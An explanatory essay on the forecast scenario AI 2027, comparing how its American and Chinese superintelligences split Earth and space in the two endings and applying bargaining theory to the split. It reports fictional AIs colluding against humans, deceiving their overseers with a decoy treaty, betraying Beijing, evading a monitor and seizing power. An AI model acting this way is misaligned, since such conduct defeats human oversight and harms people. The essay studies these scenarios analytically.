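# How AI 2027's American and Chinese superintelligences divide the spoils, and whether the split follows power

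## What do the two endings say about who is stronger and who gets what?

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a research group. It follows artificial intelligence month by month from mid-2025 to the point where machines far more capable than any human run most of the world, and it has two endings. In both, an American AI and a Chinese AI make a deal instead of fighting. The spoils they divide are control of the Earth and, above all, of the resources in space. The American AI is stronger in both endings, but it doesn't take everything in either.

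Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and in 2021 wrote a shorter scenario that got a good deal right. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the material to make it readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

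AI 2027 aims to predict accurately and recommends neither ending. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The figures that follow for chips, months of lead and research speed are therefore fictional, though heavily researched, and the authors say their research supports the story much better up to the end of 2026 than after it.

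### Before the fork

AI 2027 follows two invented companies: OpenBrain, the American leader, and DeepCent, which stands in for China's strongest AI developers. It measures the gap between them partly in months and partly in compute, the processing power, mostly AI chips, that a side can use to train and run its AIs. It also uses a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with its AIs' help than it would without them. At a multiplier of 10x, a company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. The multiplier leaves out gains from adding chips, and AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms account for only about half of current progress.

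In AI 2027, China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model), and by August the delay has shrunk to two months. But China's AIs speed up research 10x, compared with 25x for OpenBrain's. China has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies combined have 70%. DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips.

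Washington has a contingency plan to widen that gap. It could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over private industry, to hand the trailing American companies' datacenters to OpenBrain and raise its share of world compute to 50%. The Pentagon also prepares plans for physical attacks on Chinese datacenters. In Beijing, hawks press for action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. Each side can therefore hurt the other in ways that depend little on whose AI is smarter.

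AI 2027 says little about how a lead in AI turns into a lead in war. In the story, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwarfare, and the Chinese leadership concludes that small differences in AI now mean critical gaps in military capability soon afterwards. But AI 2027 never estimates either side's chance of winning a war or how much a war would destroy, so anyone who wants to derive each side's share from the balance of power has to supply those numbers.

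The two endings diverge in October 2027. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to train into it, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself. An older AI that monitors Agent-4 finds suspicious evidence, a whistleblower goes to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives decides whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other. AI 2027 compares forecasting from about this point to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

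### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and in November 2027 OpenBrain deploys 400,000 linked copies of Agent-5. DeepCent is now three months behind. China's General Secretary understands that sufficiently advanced American AI could easily bring about regime change in his country, so he offers large concessions in return for a pause. The US President refuses because America is winning.

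In this ending, the collective goes through a century of history in the first half of 2028, because AI 2027 assumes in its footnotes that Agent-5 thinks at about 200 times human speed. At that speed, a three-month delay amounts to about fifty years.

The descriptions of the two AIs also suggest a wide gap, although they refer to different times. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, is "mildly superhuman in early 2028", while Agent-5, the American one, is "wildly superintelligent" by the middle of that year, so some of the contrast may come from the months in between. But *AI 2027* dates American superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, to December 2027, so Agent-5 was already well past "mildly superhuman" by early 2028. *AI 2027* does not specify how far past.

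After the story splits into two endings, AI 2027 stops giving hard measures of which side is stronger. The race ending has no progress multiplier for either AI and no new compute figures. It also doesn't mention the takeover of rival American datacenters, so the last known balance is from August 2027, when OpenBrain had 20% of world compute and China had 10%. Both countries open special economic zones where AIs direct the building of factories, robots and weapons. Production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that figure covers one country or both. A footnote lists weapons the American side might build, including undersea drones that could trail China's nuclear submarines and destroy them all at once, leaving China unable to strike back. AI 2027 doesn't say whether such weapons would work or who has the better arsenal by 2029, only that both countries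 are "bristling with new weapons".

At some point in 2028, DeepCent-2 recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. Their goals differ somewhat, so they are not natural allies, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. *AI 2027 Response*, an online critique of the scenario, finds this cooperation implausible because of the "substantial power imbalance" between the two and the frictions of negotiating. The objection has some force because *AI 2027* doesn't explain what Agent-5 gains from a much weaker partner. One possible answer is that Agent-5 might make concessions for DeepCent-2's silence, since DeepCent-2 is the only party that really understands what Agent-5 is doing. *AI 2027* doesn't make that connection.

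The actual deal, made in 2029, is presented to the public as ending the two governments' arms buildup and replacing both AIs with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that is supposed to want both America and China to flourish. Consensus-1 actually "inherits the distorted values of both parents".

The race ending gives almost no detail about the division. The deal is a real compromise between the two misaligned AIs, which did not want to fight each other. The ending gives no percentage or even a rough word like "most", and it doesn't indicate which AI came out ahead. The deal may not even split the spoils, since the two AIs hand everything to one successor, Consensus-1, that carries both sets of goals. Each AI's share would then be the weight its goals get inside Consensus-1.

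In footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Consensus-1 serves its parent AIs, and that Agent-5 in turn serves Agent-4. Consensus-1 kills nearly all humans in 2030, and by 2035 the surface of the Earth has become "Agent-4's version of utopia". According to a footnote, Agent-4's Chinese counterpart is represented there too, perhaps with different goals, so the phrase does not mean that the American side won the planet outright. Kokotajlo and Lifland skipped the details because they did not seem important, so the footnote gives no ratio for the split.

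Agent-5 wants to avoid a fight, but beyond that, AI 2027 comes closest to explaining why it settles in a footnote about its caution toward humans. Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because delaying space colonization by a few years would reduce what it could ever reach by only a tiny fraction.

### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from one another, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts them down. It starts again with Safer-1, a model that reasons in plain English so that people can check its thinking. Safer-1 accelerates AI research barely 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4, while DeepCent keeps developing its own AI. By December 2027 the two companies run AIs of "similar capability levels".

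America's advantage is in hardware. In November the President invokes the Defense Production Act, closes the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The country as a whole has about 70%, but the rest is in small clusters, runs critical applications or is otherwise too hard to bring in. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's resulting advantage over DeepCent at 5x, which matches 50% against the 10% it gives China in August. The 5x figure is approximate. The August chapter has almost all of China's compute working for DeepCent, but a footnote puts the share at about three quarters, which would make the ratio nearer 7 to 1.

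AI 2027 expects the country with more chips to gain the advantage over time, because AIs now do all the AI research in both countries and brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of hardware. China foresees this and wants both sides to slow down. It considers going to war if it cannot get a slowdown, but the diplomats reach no agreement.

By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. Its new model, Safer-3, has a progress multiplier of 200x, compared with 150x for DeepCent-1. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China must take against them, now slow Chinese progress by 40%, up from about 25% in December. *AI 2027* does not make clear whether the 150x already includes this slowdown. If it does, OpenBrain is improving its algorithms a third faster than DeepCent. If it does not, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90x and OpenBrain is more than twice as fast. *AI 2027*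 also calls the multipliers "highly uncertain estimates" in a footnote, and they show how quickly a gap is opening, not how large it is.

The President then chooses to race for outright victory despite vague Chinese threats of war, including nuclear war. In April OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence that is aligned with its American overseers in this ending. Almost half a million superhuman AI researchers are now at work in the web version of *AI 2027*, and almost a million in the PDF. By June DeepCent-2 is "superhuman at everything" too. *AI 2027* gives no figure that directly compares the two systems, so the February numbers are still the latest measure of the gap between them when they start to bargain.

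In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly starts bargaining with Safer-4. It betrays its Chinese masters because it cares nothing for China, wants to gather power, compute and certain kinds of information forever, and sees the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle. Safer-4 replies that it will one day help its American masters fill the universe with colonies for themselves and their allies. Both AIs want resources in space, but only Safer-4 cares much about the Earth.

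In AI 2027, the Americans and their AI are "more powerful" than the Chinese side, including DeepCent-2, and "therefore" Safer-4 gets property rights to "most of the resources in space", while DeepCent gets "the rest". On Earth, Safer-4 may do more or less as it likes. If it wants to overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 agrees in return for "an extra few percent of resources".

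That "therefore" is the only point in either ending where AI 2027 derives a share from strength. The strength is that of two coalitions, so it includes armies, factories and chips as well as the quality of the AIs, even though China gets no part of what its own AI wins in space. "Most" could mean 55% or 99%. The "few percent" is the only quantity in the deal, and it has no baseline, so it might be added to 5% or to 40%. It is also conditional. Around 2030 the Chinese government does fall, after its AI systems sabotage its attempt to put down protests, and the superintelligences on both sides had been planning this for years. So Safer-4 presumably took up the offer and gave up the extra few percent, though AI 2027 never states this.

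Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a footnote that the process that fixes the exact allocation "resembles a game-theoretic calculation more than it does a traditional negotiation". Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. So within the story, both AIs can compute an exact split, but readers get neither the split nor the formula. Bargaining theory has more than one formula that would fit this description, and they can give different answers.

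Since neither AI trusts the other, they have Consensus-1 enforce the terms and get both countries to gradually replace their chips with hardware that can run only Consensus-1. Beijing and the public see only a decoy peace treaty, while Safer-4 reports the real discussion to the White House.

It is less clear which humans benefit from Safer-4's share. The colonies are for Americans and their allies, but Safer-4 answers to the Oversight Committee, a group of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power, and a footnote lists the allocation of property rights in space among the questions that still need a collective decision.

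The authors wrote this ending second because they wanted a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point, and they needed several attempts to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. A deal that leaves most of space to the aligned AI helps produce that outcome. The step from "more powerful" to "most" is therefore best read as an assumption of the story, with no published calculation behind it.

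| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who bargains | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Safer-4, aligned, and DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| For whom | Agent-5 for Agent-4; DeepCent-2 for itself | Safer-4 for its American overseers; DeepCent-2 for itself, against Beijing |
| When | Pact against the humans in 2028; deal in 2029 | July 2028 |
| Measures of strength | DeepCent three months behind (November 2027); DeepCent-2 "mildly superhuman" (early 2028), Agent-5 "wildly superintelligent" (mid-2028) | Similar capability, but 5x the compute for OpenBrain (December 2027); research multipliers of 200x and 150x, with American cyberattacks slowing China by 40% (February 2028) |
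| Stated share | None; Consensus-1 inherits the values of both AIs | Safer-4: "most of the resources in space" and a free hand on Earth. DeepCent-2: "the rest", plus "an extra few percent" if it lets China's government fall |
| Stated reason | The AIs did not want to have to fight each other | Safer-4 and its partners are more powerful; a process like a game-theoretic calculation sets the exact allocation |

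## How does bargaining theory turn the odds of a war into a share?

Calculating each AI's share requires the odds of a war and the damage it would do, and *AI 2027* gives neither. Gatlen Culp's *AI 2027 Response* offers some odds in passing for an open fight between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI: a 40% chance that Agent-5 wins, a 10% chance that the Chinese AI wins, and a 50% chance that the fight destroys both. Culp meant these as a baseline to reason from, did not argue for them, and warned readers to take his game theory with a grain of salt. They are only an illustration, but a good one, because three reasonable ways of turning them into a share give very different answers: 80/20, 65/35 and 50/50, with the American share first.

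### The splits that beat war for both sides

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight. War destroys lives and resources, so two rational states that can foresee roughly how a war would end should be able to agree on something close to that result and keep what fighting would have destroyed. Fearon put this argument into a small model that also fits the two AIs.

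Suppose the spoils are worth 1 and a war would have one winner, who takes everything. The American AI wins with probability p and the Chinese AI with probability 1 − p. War costs the American side c_A and the Chinese side c_C, measured as fractions of the spoils. Each side's war payoff is its expected winnings minus its costs, which is p − c_A for the American AI and 1 − p − c_C for the Chinese AI.

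Culp's odds need converting before they fit the bargaining model, because half the time nobody wins. Agent-5 wins 40 of every 50 wars that have a winner, so its win probability, p, is 0.8. But it wins only 40% of all wars, so its war payoff is 0.4, and its cost of war, c_A, is the difference between p and that payoff, 0.4. The Chinese AI has a win probability of 0.2 and a war payoff of 0.1, so its cost, c_C, is 0.1. The conversion assumes that each AI considers mutual destruction exactly as bad as losing.

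If a deal gives the American AI a share x of the spoils, the Chinese AI gets 1 − x. The American AI prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − c_A. The Chinese AI prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_C, which means x is less than p + c_C. So both sides prefer any American share between p − c_A and p + c_C to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. With Culp's odds it runs from 0.4 to 0.9. Its width, c_A + c_C, is the surplus, the part of the spoils that the two sides together expect to lose in a war and can share if they don't fight. Here the surplus is 0.5.

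In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 if they agree on how, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus the $20), so neither should accept less. Every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

The costs of war in the model, c_A and c_C, are relative to the value of the prize. Fearon points out that they would be large even in a mild war if the two sides had little to gain from winning. The two superintelligences have so much to gain in space that the loss of some datacenters and factories is close to nothing by comparison. (Safer-4, which cares about the Earth, would give more weight to the loss of cities.) Agent-5 hardly minds a delay of a few years, so even a war that set the winner back that far would add little to the cost. But c_A and c_C can be large if there is a substantial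 chance that nobody wins, or that the war ruins the spoils themselves. In Culp's odds, the 50% chance of mutual destruction accounts for the entire cost of war.

One of the three assumptions behind the bargaining range is that both sides know there is one true probability of winning. If each side overestimates its own chances, the range can shrink or seem to disappear, which is one way talks fail. The calculations in this section make the stronger assumption that both AIs know this probability, p, exactly.

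The sides also must not seek risk, meaning that each must value a guaranteed half of the spoils at least as much as a coin toss for everything. Fearon compares leaders who seek risk to compulsive gamblers. The calculations here assume that both AIs are risk-neutral, so a share of x is worth x to them. Dislike of risk would widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and if both disliked it, such deals would exist even if war cost nothing.

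Finally, the prize has to be divisible. Fearon thinks this is rarely an obstacle, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have allotted construction contracts by lottery without going to war. Before the Franco-Prussian War, France and Prussia could in principle have let two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, but domestic politics made that unthinkable. Resources in space look easy to divide. In the race ending, however, the two AIs hand everything to a single successor, and Culp doubts that anyone could extract the values of two very different AIs and combine them in one system within a reasonable time. If he is right, the prize in that ending would be hard to divide, as the Spanish throne was.

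The bargaining range rules out little. With Culp's odds, both AIs would prefer either a 41/59 or an 89/11 split (American share first) to war. If the American AI could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would ask for just under 90%. If the Chinese AI could, it would leave the American AI just over 40%. Any split in between is possible without a theory of how the two sides choose.

### Dividing by strength

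An obvious choice is to set each side's share equal to its chance of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's model to states racing to build superintelligence. It assumes that rational states would divide the stakes roughly in proportion to their military strength, and its example is a country called Strongland with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. Agent-5's win probability is also 80%, so this proportional split would give it 80% of the spoils.

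Culp reached the same numbers with a lottery, an idea he credits to Alek Westover and calls a kind of Russian roulette. The two AIs would agree to a draw that deletes Agent-5 with 20% probability and the Chinese AI with 80% probability, and the survivor would take control. This removes the 50% chance of mutual destruction and scales the other two chances up to total 100%, so each AI doubles its chance of winning. Culp doubts that either AI could trust the other to go through with the deletion.

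An AI that is neutral about risk values an 80% chance of everything as much as a certain 80%, so the lottery is equivalent to an 80/20 split. It works even when the AIs cannot divide the prize, but it doesn't settle what the odds should be, because draws at 65/35 or 50/50 would also beat war for both AIs.

The case for an 80/20 split is that both AIs gain in the same proportion, since each doubles what it would expect from war. But Agent-5 gains 0.4 and the Chinese AI gains 0.1, so they also split the surplus of 0.5 80/20. A proportional split therefore counts strength twice, once in what each side could get by fighting and again in how they share what they save by not fighting. Agent-5's strength explains why it can turn down anything below 0.4, but dividing the surplus by strength needs a separate argument. The surplus exists only if both AIs agree to a deal, and the weaker one can destroy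 it by refusing as easily as the stronger one can.

### Nash: equal gains over no deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, economists had until then mostly believed that the answer depended on a vague "bargaining ability" that their theories could not describe. Nash assumed that both people are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He measured each person's gain from what that person gets if the two fail to cooperate, which economists now call the disagreement point.

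Nash then set out conditions that any reasonable solution should meet. The bargainers never settle on a deal if another available deal is better for both. If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally, which is how Nash expressed equal bargaining skill. If other options disappear, they still choose the same deal, because two people who would agree on it with many options open should also agree on it with fewer. Finally, Nash measured each person's satisfaction in arbitrary units, so doubling every number on one person's scale should not change the deal.

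The only rule that meets all of these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. This is the Nash bargaining solution. The proof starts by rescaling both people's satisfaction so that this deal gives each a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that total more than 2, because a mixture of such a deal and the (1, 1) deal would have an even larger product. So all the available deals fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains never total more than 2. In that larger set, symmetry and the rule against waste leave only (1, 1). Since (1, 1) was also available in the original set, dropping the extra options doesn't change the answer.

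Suppose the two AIs go to war if they fail to agree. The disagreement point is then their war payoffs, 0.4 for Agent-5 and 0.1 for the Chinese AI. If a deal gives Agent-5 a share x, Agent-5 gains x − 0.4 and the Chinese AI gains 0.9 − x. The product of these gains is 0.04 when x is 0.8, and 0.06 when x is 0.7 or 0.6. It peaks at 0.0625 when x is 0.65, where each AI gains 0.25.

The two gains always add up to 0.5, and two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. So each AI gets its war payoff plus half the surplus, which is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 for Agent-5 and 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 for the Chinese AI. In general, the American share is (p − c_A) + (c_A + c_C)/2, or p + (c_C − c_A)/2. Nash noticed that people who can pay each other in money likewise end up with equal profits.

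There is an intuitive reason for each side to get half the surplus. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, built a model in which tougher bargaining raises the risk that talks collapse. The side with the bigger share has more to lose from a collapse, so it has less reason to be tough. The same reasoning works here if losses are measured against the war payoffs. Under an 80/20 deal, Agent-5 would lose 0.4 if the talks ended in war and the Chinese AI would lose only 0.1, so the Chinese AI can risk pushing harder. The pressure stops when both would lose 0.25.

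*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different list of four conditions and derives a different rule from Nash's. Both rules give 65/35 in this example, as would any rule that avoids waste and treats interchangeable sides alike. The two AIs are interchangeable in their gains over the war payoffs, because each can gain anything from 0 to 0.5 at the other's expense. The two rules can differ when the sides value extra shares differently, for example because one of them dislikes risk.

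The assumption of equal skill matters more, since Agent-5 may be the better negotiator. Rasmusen's model allows for this with a number for bargaining strength. If Agent-5 gets a fraction w of the surplus, its share is 0.4 + 0.5w, which reaches 0.8 when w is also 0.8. In general, if a war would destroy the same fraction of the spoils whoever wins, the split is proportional to the odds only when each side's bargaining strength equals its win probability, and there is no obvious reason why the two should match. Skill may also matter less here than between people, because much of human negotiating skill consists of bluffing and reading the other side, and neither helps much if both AIs already know the odds and each other's preferences.

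Using war as the disagreement point has a more basic problem. Nash limited his 1950 paper to situations in which neither person can affect the other without consent, such as trade between two nations or wage talks between an employer and a union. War is not such a situation, so putting war payoffs into Nash's formula goes beyond what he analysed. It may also be a mistake, because an AI whose offer is turned down does not have to go to war and can make another offer.

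### Rubinstein: patience

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modeled the negotiation itself. One side proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. They alternate with no limit on the number of rounds, and the only pressure to agree is that a deal is worth less the later it comes. Rubinstein also ruled out empty threats. A side can announce that its offer is final, but this has no effect unless that side would actually want to walk away if the other refused.

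Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of what both sides eventually get by 10%, and the side making an offer keeps a share k. A side that rejects an offer makes the next one and keeps k then, which is worth 0.9k now. So the current proposer has to offer 0.9k, and the other side has no reason to hold out for more. The two shares add up to 1, so k + 0.9k = 1, which gives the side that opens the talks about 52.6% and the other 47.4%. Shorter gaps between offers reduce the loss from delay. If the loss is only 1% per round, the opening side gets 50.25%, and as the loss approaches zero, the split approaches 50% each.

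The two sides agree at once, so neither loses anything to delay, but the amount each would lose by waiting still determines the split. If the Chinese AI would lose three times as much from each month of waiting as the American AI, the American AI gets three quarters of the spoils when offers follow each other quickly. Each side's share is proportional to the other side's rate of loss. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so two AIs that would each lose a billionth of the spoils per year divide them the same way as two that would each lose a tenth.

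This makes it hard to use what *AI 2027* reveals about patience. Agent-5 hardly minds waiting, but the scenario gives no comparable figure for DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 may not mind either, but assuming the two are equally patient is a guess.

The result also depends on how the model treats waiting, and a small change there can turn an even split into a complete victory for one side. Rubinstein looked at a second case in which each side loses a fixed amount for every round of talks instead of a percentage. If the side that loses less per round makes the first offer, it takes everything, however small the difference. If the other side makes the first offer, it keeps only the amount its rival loses in one round. A percentage loss seems a better description of two AIs waiting to colonize space, because each year of delay puts a little more of the universe out of reach.

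Agent-5's military advantage doesn't affect any of these shares. If both sides are equally patient, they split the spoils 50/50 whether Agent-5 has an 80% or a 99% chance of winning a war.

### War as an outside option

That account is incomplete, because either AI can stop talking and attack. War is then what economists call an outside option, which a side gets by ending the talks for good. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised the common practice of treating outside options as the disagreement point in Nash's formula. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would really leave to take it, a result called the outside option principle.

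In Culp's example, Agent-5 can expect 0.5 from continued talks if both AIs are equally patient, and 0.4 from a war. Carrying out a threat to fight would leave it worse off, and DeepCent-2 knows that. DeepCent-2 has even less reason to fight, since a war is worth only 0.1 to it. Neither AI's threat changes the 50/50 split.

In Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's account, a threat has force when one side's outside option is worth more than it would otherwise get from the talks. The other side then has to match that option but doesn't have to offer more. In the limit of quick offers, the side with the good outside option gets exactly what the option is worth, and the other side keeps the rest. An outside option therefore sets a minimum for a side's share, and it has no effect on the split if that side would get more anyway.

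The rules about when a side may leave affect the 50/50 result. In the standard model, a side can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to save the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein cite later work by Shaked in which a side can instead leave right after the other refuses its offer. Shaked had in mind markets where people make binding deals quickly over the telephone. In that version, "this is my final offer" can be believable, and more than one split is possible. Two AIs that exchange offers at electronic speed may be closer to a telephone market, in which case the 50/50 result is less secure.

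The split also depends on each side's inside option, which is what it earns while the talks go on. The 50/50 result assumes that neither AI gets any of the spoils before there is a deal. Suppose instead that the American AI's benefits during the talks would be worth 20% of the spoils if they lasted forever, and the Chinese AI's would be worth 10%. Each side's gains would then be measured from those amounts, and dividing the remaining 70% equally would give 55/45. Inside options of zero are a reasonable first guess, since most of the spoils are in space and neither AI can safely take them before the two settle.

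### Which version of "no deal" fits the two AIs?

So war could be the disagreement point, which gives 65/35, or only an outside option, which gives 50/50. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) explains how to choose between them by comparing two versions of the alternating-offers model. In one, the sides settle because delay makes a deal worth less to them. In the other, they settle because each refusal carries a small risk that the talks will break down. Both versions lead to Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but gains are measured from what the sides get while they keep talking in the first version, and from what they get after a breakdown in the second.

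In the breakdown version, suppose each refusal carries a 10% chance of accidental war. Using Culp's odds, with war payoffs of 0.4 for Agent-5 and 0.1 for the Chinese AI, a Chinese AI that turns down an offer has a 90% chance of getting its counter-offer and a 10% chance of getting 0.1. Agent-5 has to offer it as much as it expects to get by refusing, and the Chinese AI has to do the same for Agent-5. This gives Agent-5 66.3% if it makes the first offer and 63.7% if the Chinese AI does. With a 1% risk after each refusal, Agent-5 gets 65.1% when it goes first. As the risk shrinks, the split approaches the 65/35 that Nash's formula gives.

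For the race ending, the risk that talks break down seems to explain a settlement better than impatience does. Agent-5 can wait, but by 2029 two heavily armed governments face each other and could start a war that neither AI chose. That favours 65/35. But the talks could also end because humans discover the plot and shut down both AIs. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Agent-5 is cautious because the humans still have the physical advantage and nuclear weapons and might stop it permanently. If a shutdown is the main danger, a breakdown leaves each AI with nothing. Gains are then measured from zero and the split is 50/50 again, with each side's expected payoff from war only setting a minimum for its share.

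### The effect of a less destructive war

Culp's 50% chance of mutual destruction is high. For comparison, suppose that the American AI has a 90% chance of winning and that a war would destroy 30% of the spoils, whoever wins. A risk-neutral AI would treat that loss the same as a 30% chance that nobody survives to use the spoils.

The war payoffs are now 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for the American AI and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the Chinese AI. The costs are c_A = 0.27 and c_C = 0.03, so the bargaining range for the American AI's share runs from 0.63 to 0.93, and the surplus is 0.3. A proportional split gives 90/10. Nash's formula adds half the surplus to each war payoff and gives 78/22. If the two AIs are equally patient, bargaining without the option of war would give the American AI 0.5. That is less than the 0.63 it expects from fighting, so its threat to fight is credible this time. The Chinese AI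 has to offer it 0.63, which gives 63/37.

In that last result, the weaker AI gets the entire surplus, moving from a war payoff of 0.07 to a share of 0.37. This happens because the American AI has no way to press for more. Its only threat is to fight, and once a deal gives it 0.63, fighting would no longer make it better off.

| Method | What "no deal" means | 40% / 10% / 50% odds | 90% win chance, 30% destroyed |
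| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional split, including Culp's lottery | A war with the destruction left out | 80/20 | 90/10 |
| Nash's solution from the war payoffs | The talks break down and war follows | 65/35 | 78/22 |
| Outside option principle, equal patience | The talks continue, and either AI may choose war | 50/50 | 63/37 |

The two examples differ in both the American AI's chance of winning and the destructiveness of the war. If a war destroys a fraction d of the spoils whoever wins, then c_A is p × d and c_C is (1 − p) × d. Nash's formula becomes p × (1 − d) + d/2, an average of the win probability and one half, with weight d on one half. The American AI's share therefore equals its win probability when war would destroy nothing, and moves toward one half as destruction increases, reaching it when war would destroy everything. To show the effect of destruction alone, the next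 table varies it while keeping the American AI's win probability at 80%.

| Share of the spoils that a war destroys | Bargaining range for the American share | Proportional split | Nash's solution | Outside option principle, equal patience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% only | 80/20 | 80/20 | 80/20 |
| 10% | 72% to 82% | 80/20 | 77/23 | 72/28 |
| 30% | 56% to 86% | 80/20 | 71/29 | 56/44 |
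| 50% | 40% to 90% | 80/20 | 65/35 | 50/50 |
| 90% | 8% to 98% | 80/20 | 53/47 | 50/50 |

The methods give the same split when war destroys nothing, but their results diverge as war becomes more destructive. Under the outside option principle, the American AI's threat to fight stops affecting the split once a war would destroy more than 37.5% of the spoils, because the AI's expected payoff from war is then less than half of them. Under Nash's formula, its advantage shrinks gradually.

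Nash's split moves toward equality only because this kind of destruction hurts the stronger side more. The favourite expects to win most of the spoils, so it loses most when they are destroyed. In Culp's example, war lowers Agent-5's expected payoff by 0.4 and the Chinese AI's by 0.1. Equal losses don't move the split toward equality. If Fearon's two players still pay $20 each to fight for the $100, but one of them has an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth $60 to the favourite and nothing to the other. Nash's formula then gives the favourite $80, matching its odds. If the weaker side loses more from fighting, the stronger side can even get more than its win probability. With p at 0.8, a loss of 0.05 for the stronger side and 0.15 for the weaker one gives an 85/15 split.

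For two AIs that want the resources of space, either side's losses of hardware and time are tiny compared with the prize. But a real chance that the war leaves no winner, or ruins what they are fighting over, could move the split far from each side's odds of winning.

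## Why does the weaker AI accept its share, and why does the stronger one leave it anything?

DeepCent-2, the weaker AI, can either take a guaranteed share of space or fight for a small chance of all of it. In the earlier example, where the American AI has a 90% chance of winning and a war destroys 30% of the spoils, fighting is worth 7% of the spoils to DeepCent-2, so it should accept any share above that. The smaller its chance of winning, the smaller the share it should accept, but even a tiny share would be enormous. AI 2027 says there are good theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years, so 1% of that space would contain whole galaxies.

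DeepCent-2's odds are also slightly worse than China's, because if China won, DeepCent-2 would still have to take control from its human masters. That may not be hard, since by mid-2028 in the slowdown ending it advises the government and works inside the military. But if China has a 10% chance of winning and DeepCent-2 then has a 90% chance of taking control, its own chance of winning is 9%.

The American AI's restraint needs more explaining, because it would probably win a war. It might still share the spoils if war could ruin both sides. Suppose, using invented odds, that a war has a 5% chance of leaving no winner, and that the American AI has a 99% chance of winning otherwise. Its expected payoff from war is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94% of the spoils, so any deal in which it gives up less than about 6% is better than fighting. Under Nash's formula, it would give up about 3.5%. DeepCent-2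 would then get more than three times what it could expect from a war, and the American AI would still be better off than if it fought. Most of DeepCent-2's share comes from the 5% chance of mutual ruin, and its 1% chance of winning adds little.

According to the short summary on AI 2027's website, the slowdown deal gives the Chinese AI some resources deep in space in return for cooperating now.

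### What a war would cost

By 2029 in the race ending, both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison infantry, bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones, and new nuclear missiles and interceptors. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in a footnote that the American side might also build tiny attack drones, which a few spies could smuggle into a country and launch at datacenters from a few kilometres away. In the slowdown ending, the AIs make their deal in July 2028, when the robot armies are still much smaller than the human ones. A war then would involve millions of human soldiers and perhaps nuclear weapons. Safer-3 has also told its overseers that it could design a mirror-life microbe, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, that would probably destroy the biosphere.

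The AIs could repair most of the physical damage fairly quickly. In AI 2027, the robot economy could double in about a year even without trading with humans. A side that lost half its factories would need about a year to rebuild them. If it lost 90%, it would need a little over three years, and if it lost 99.9%, about ten, as long as enough survived to restart.

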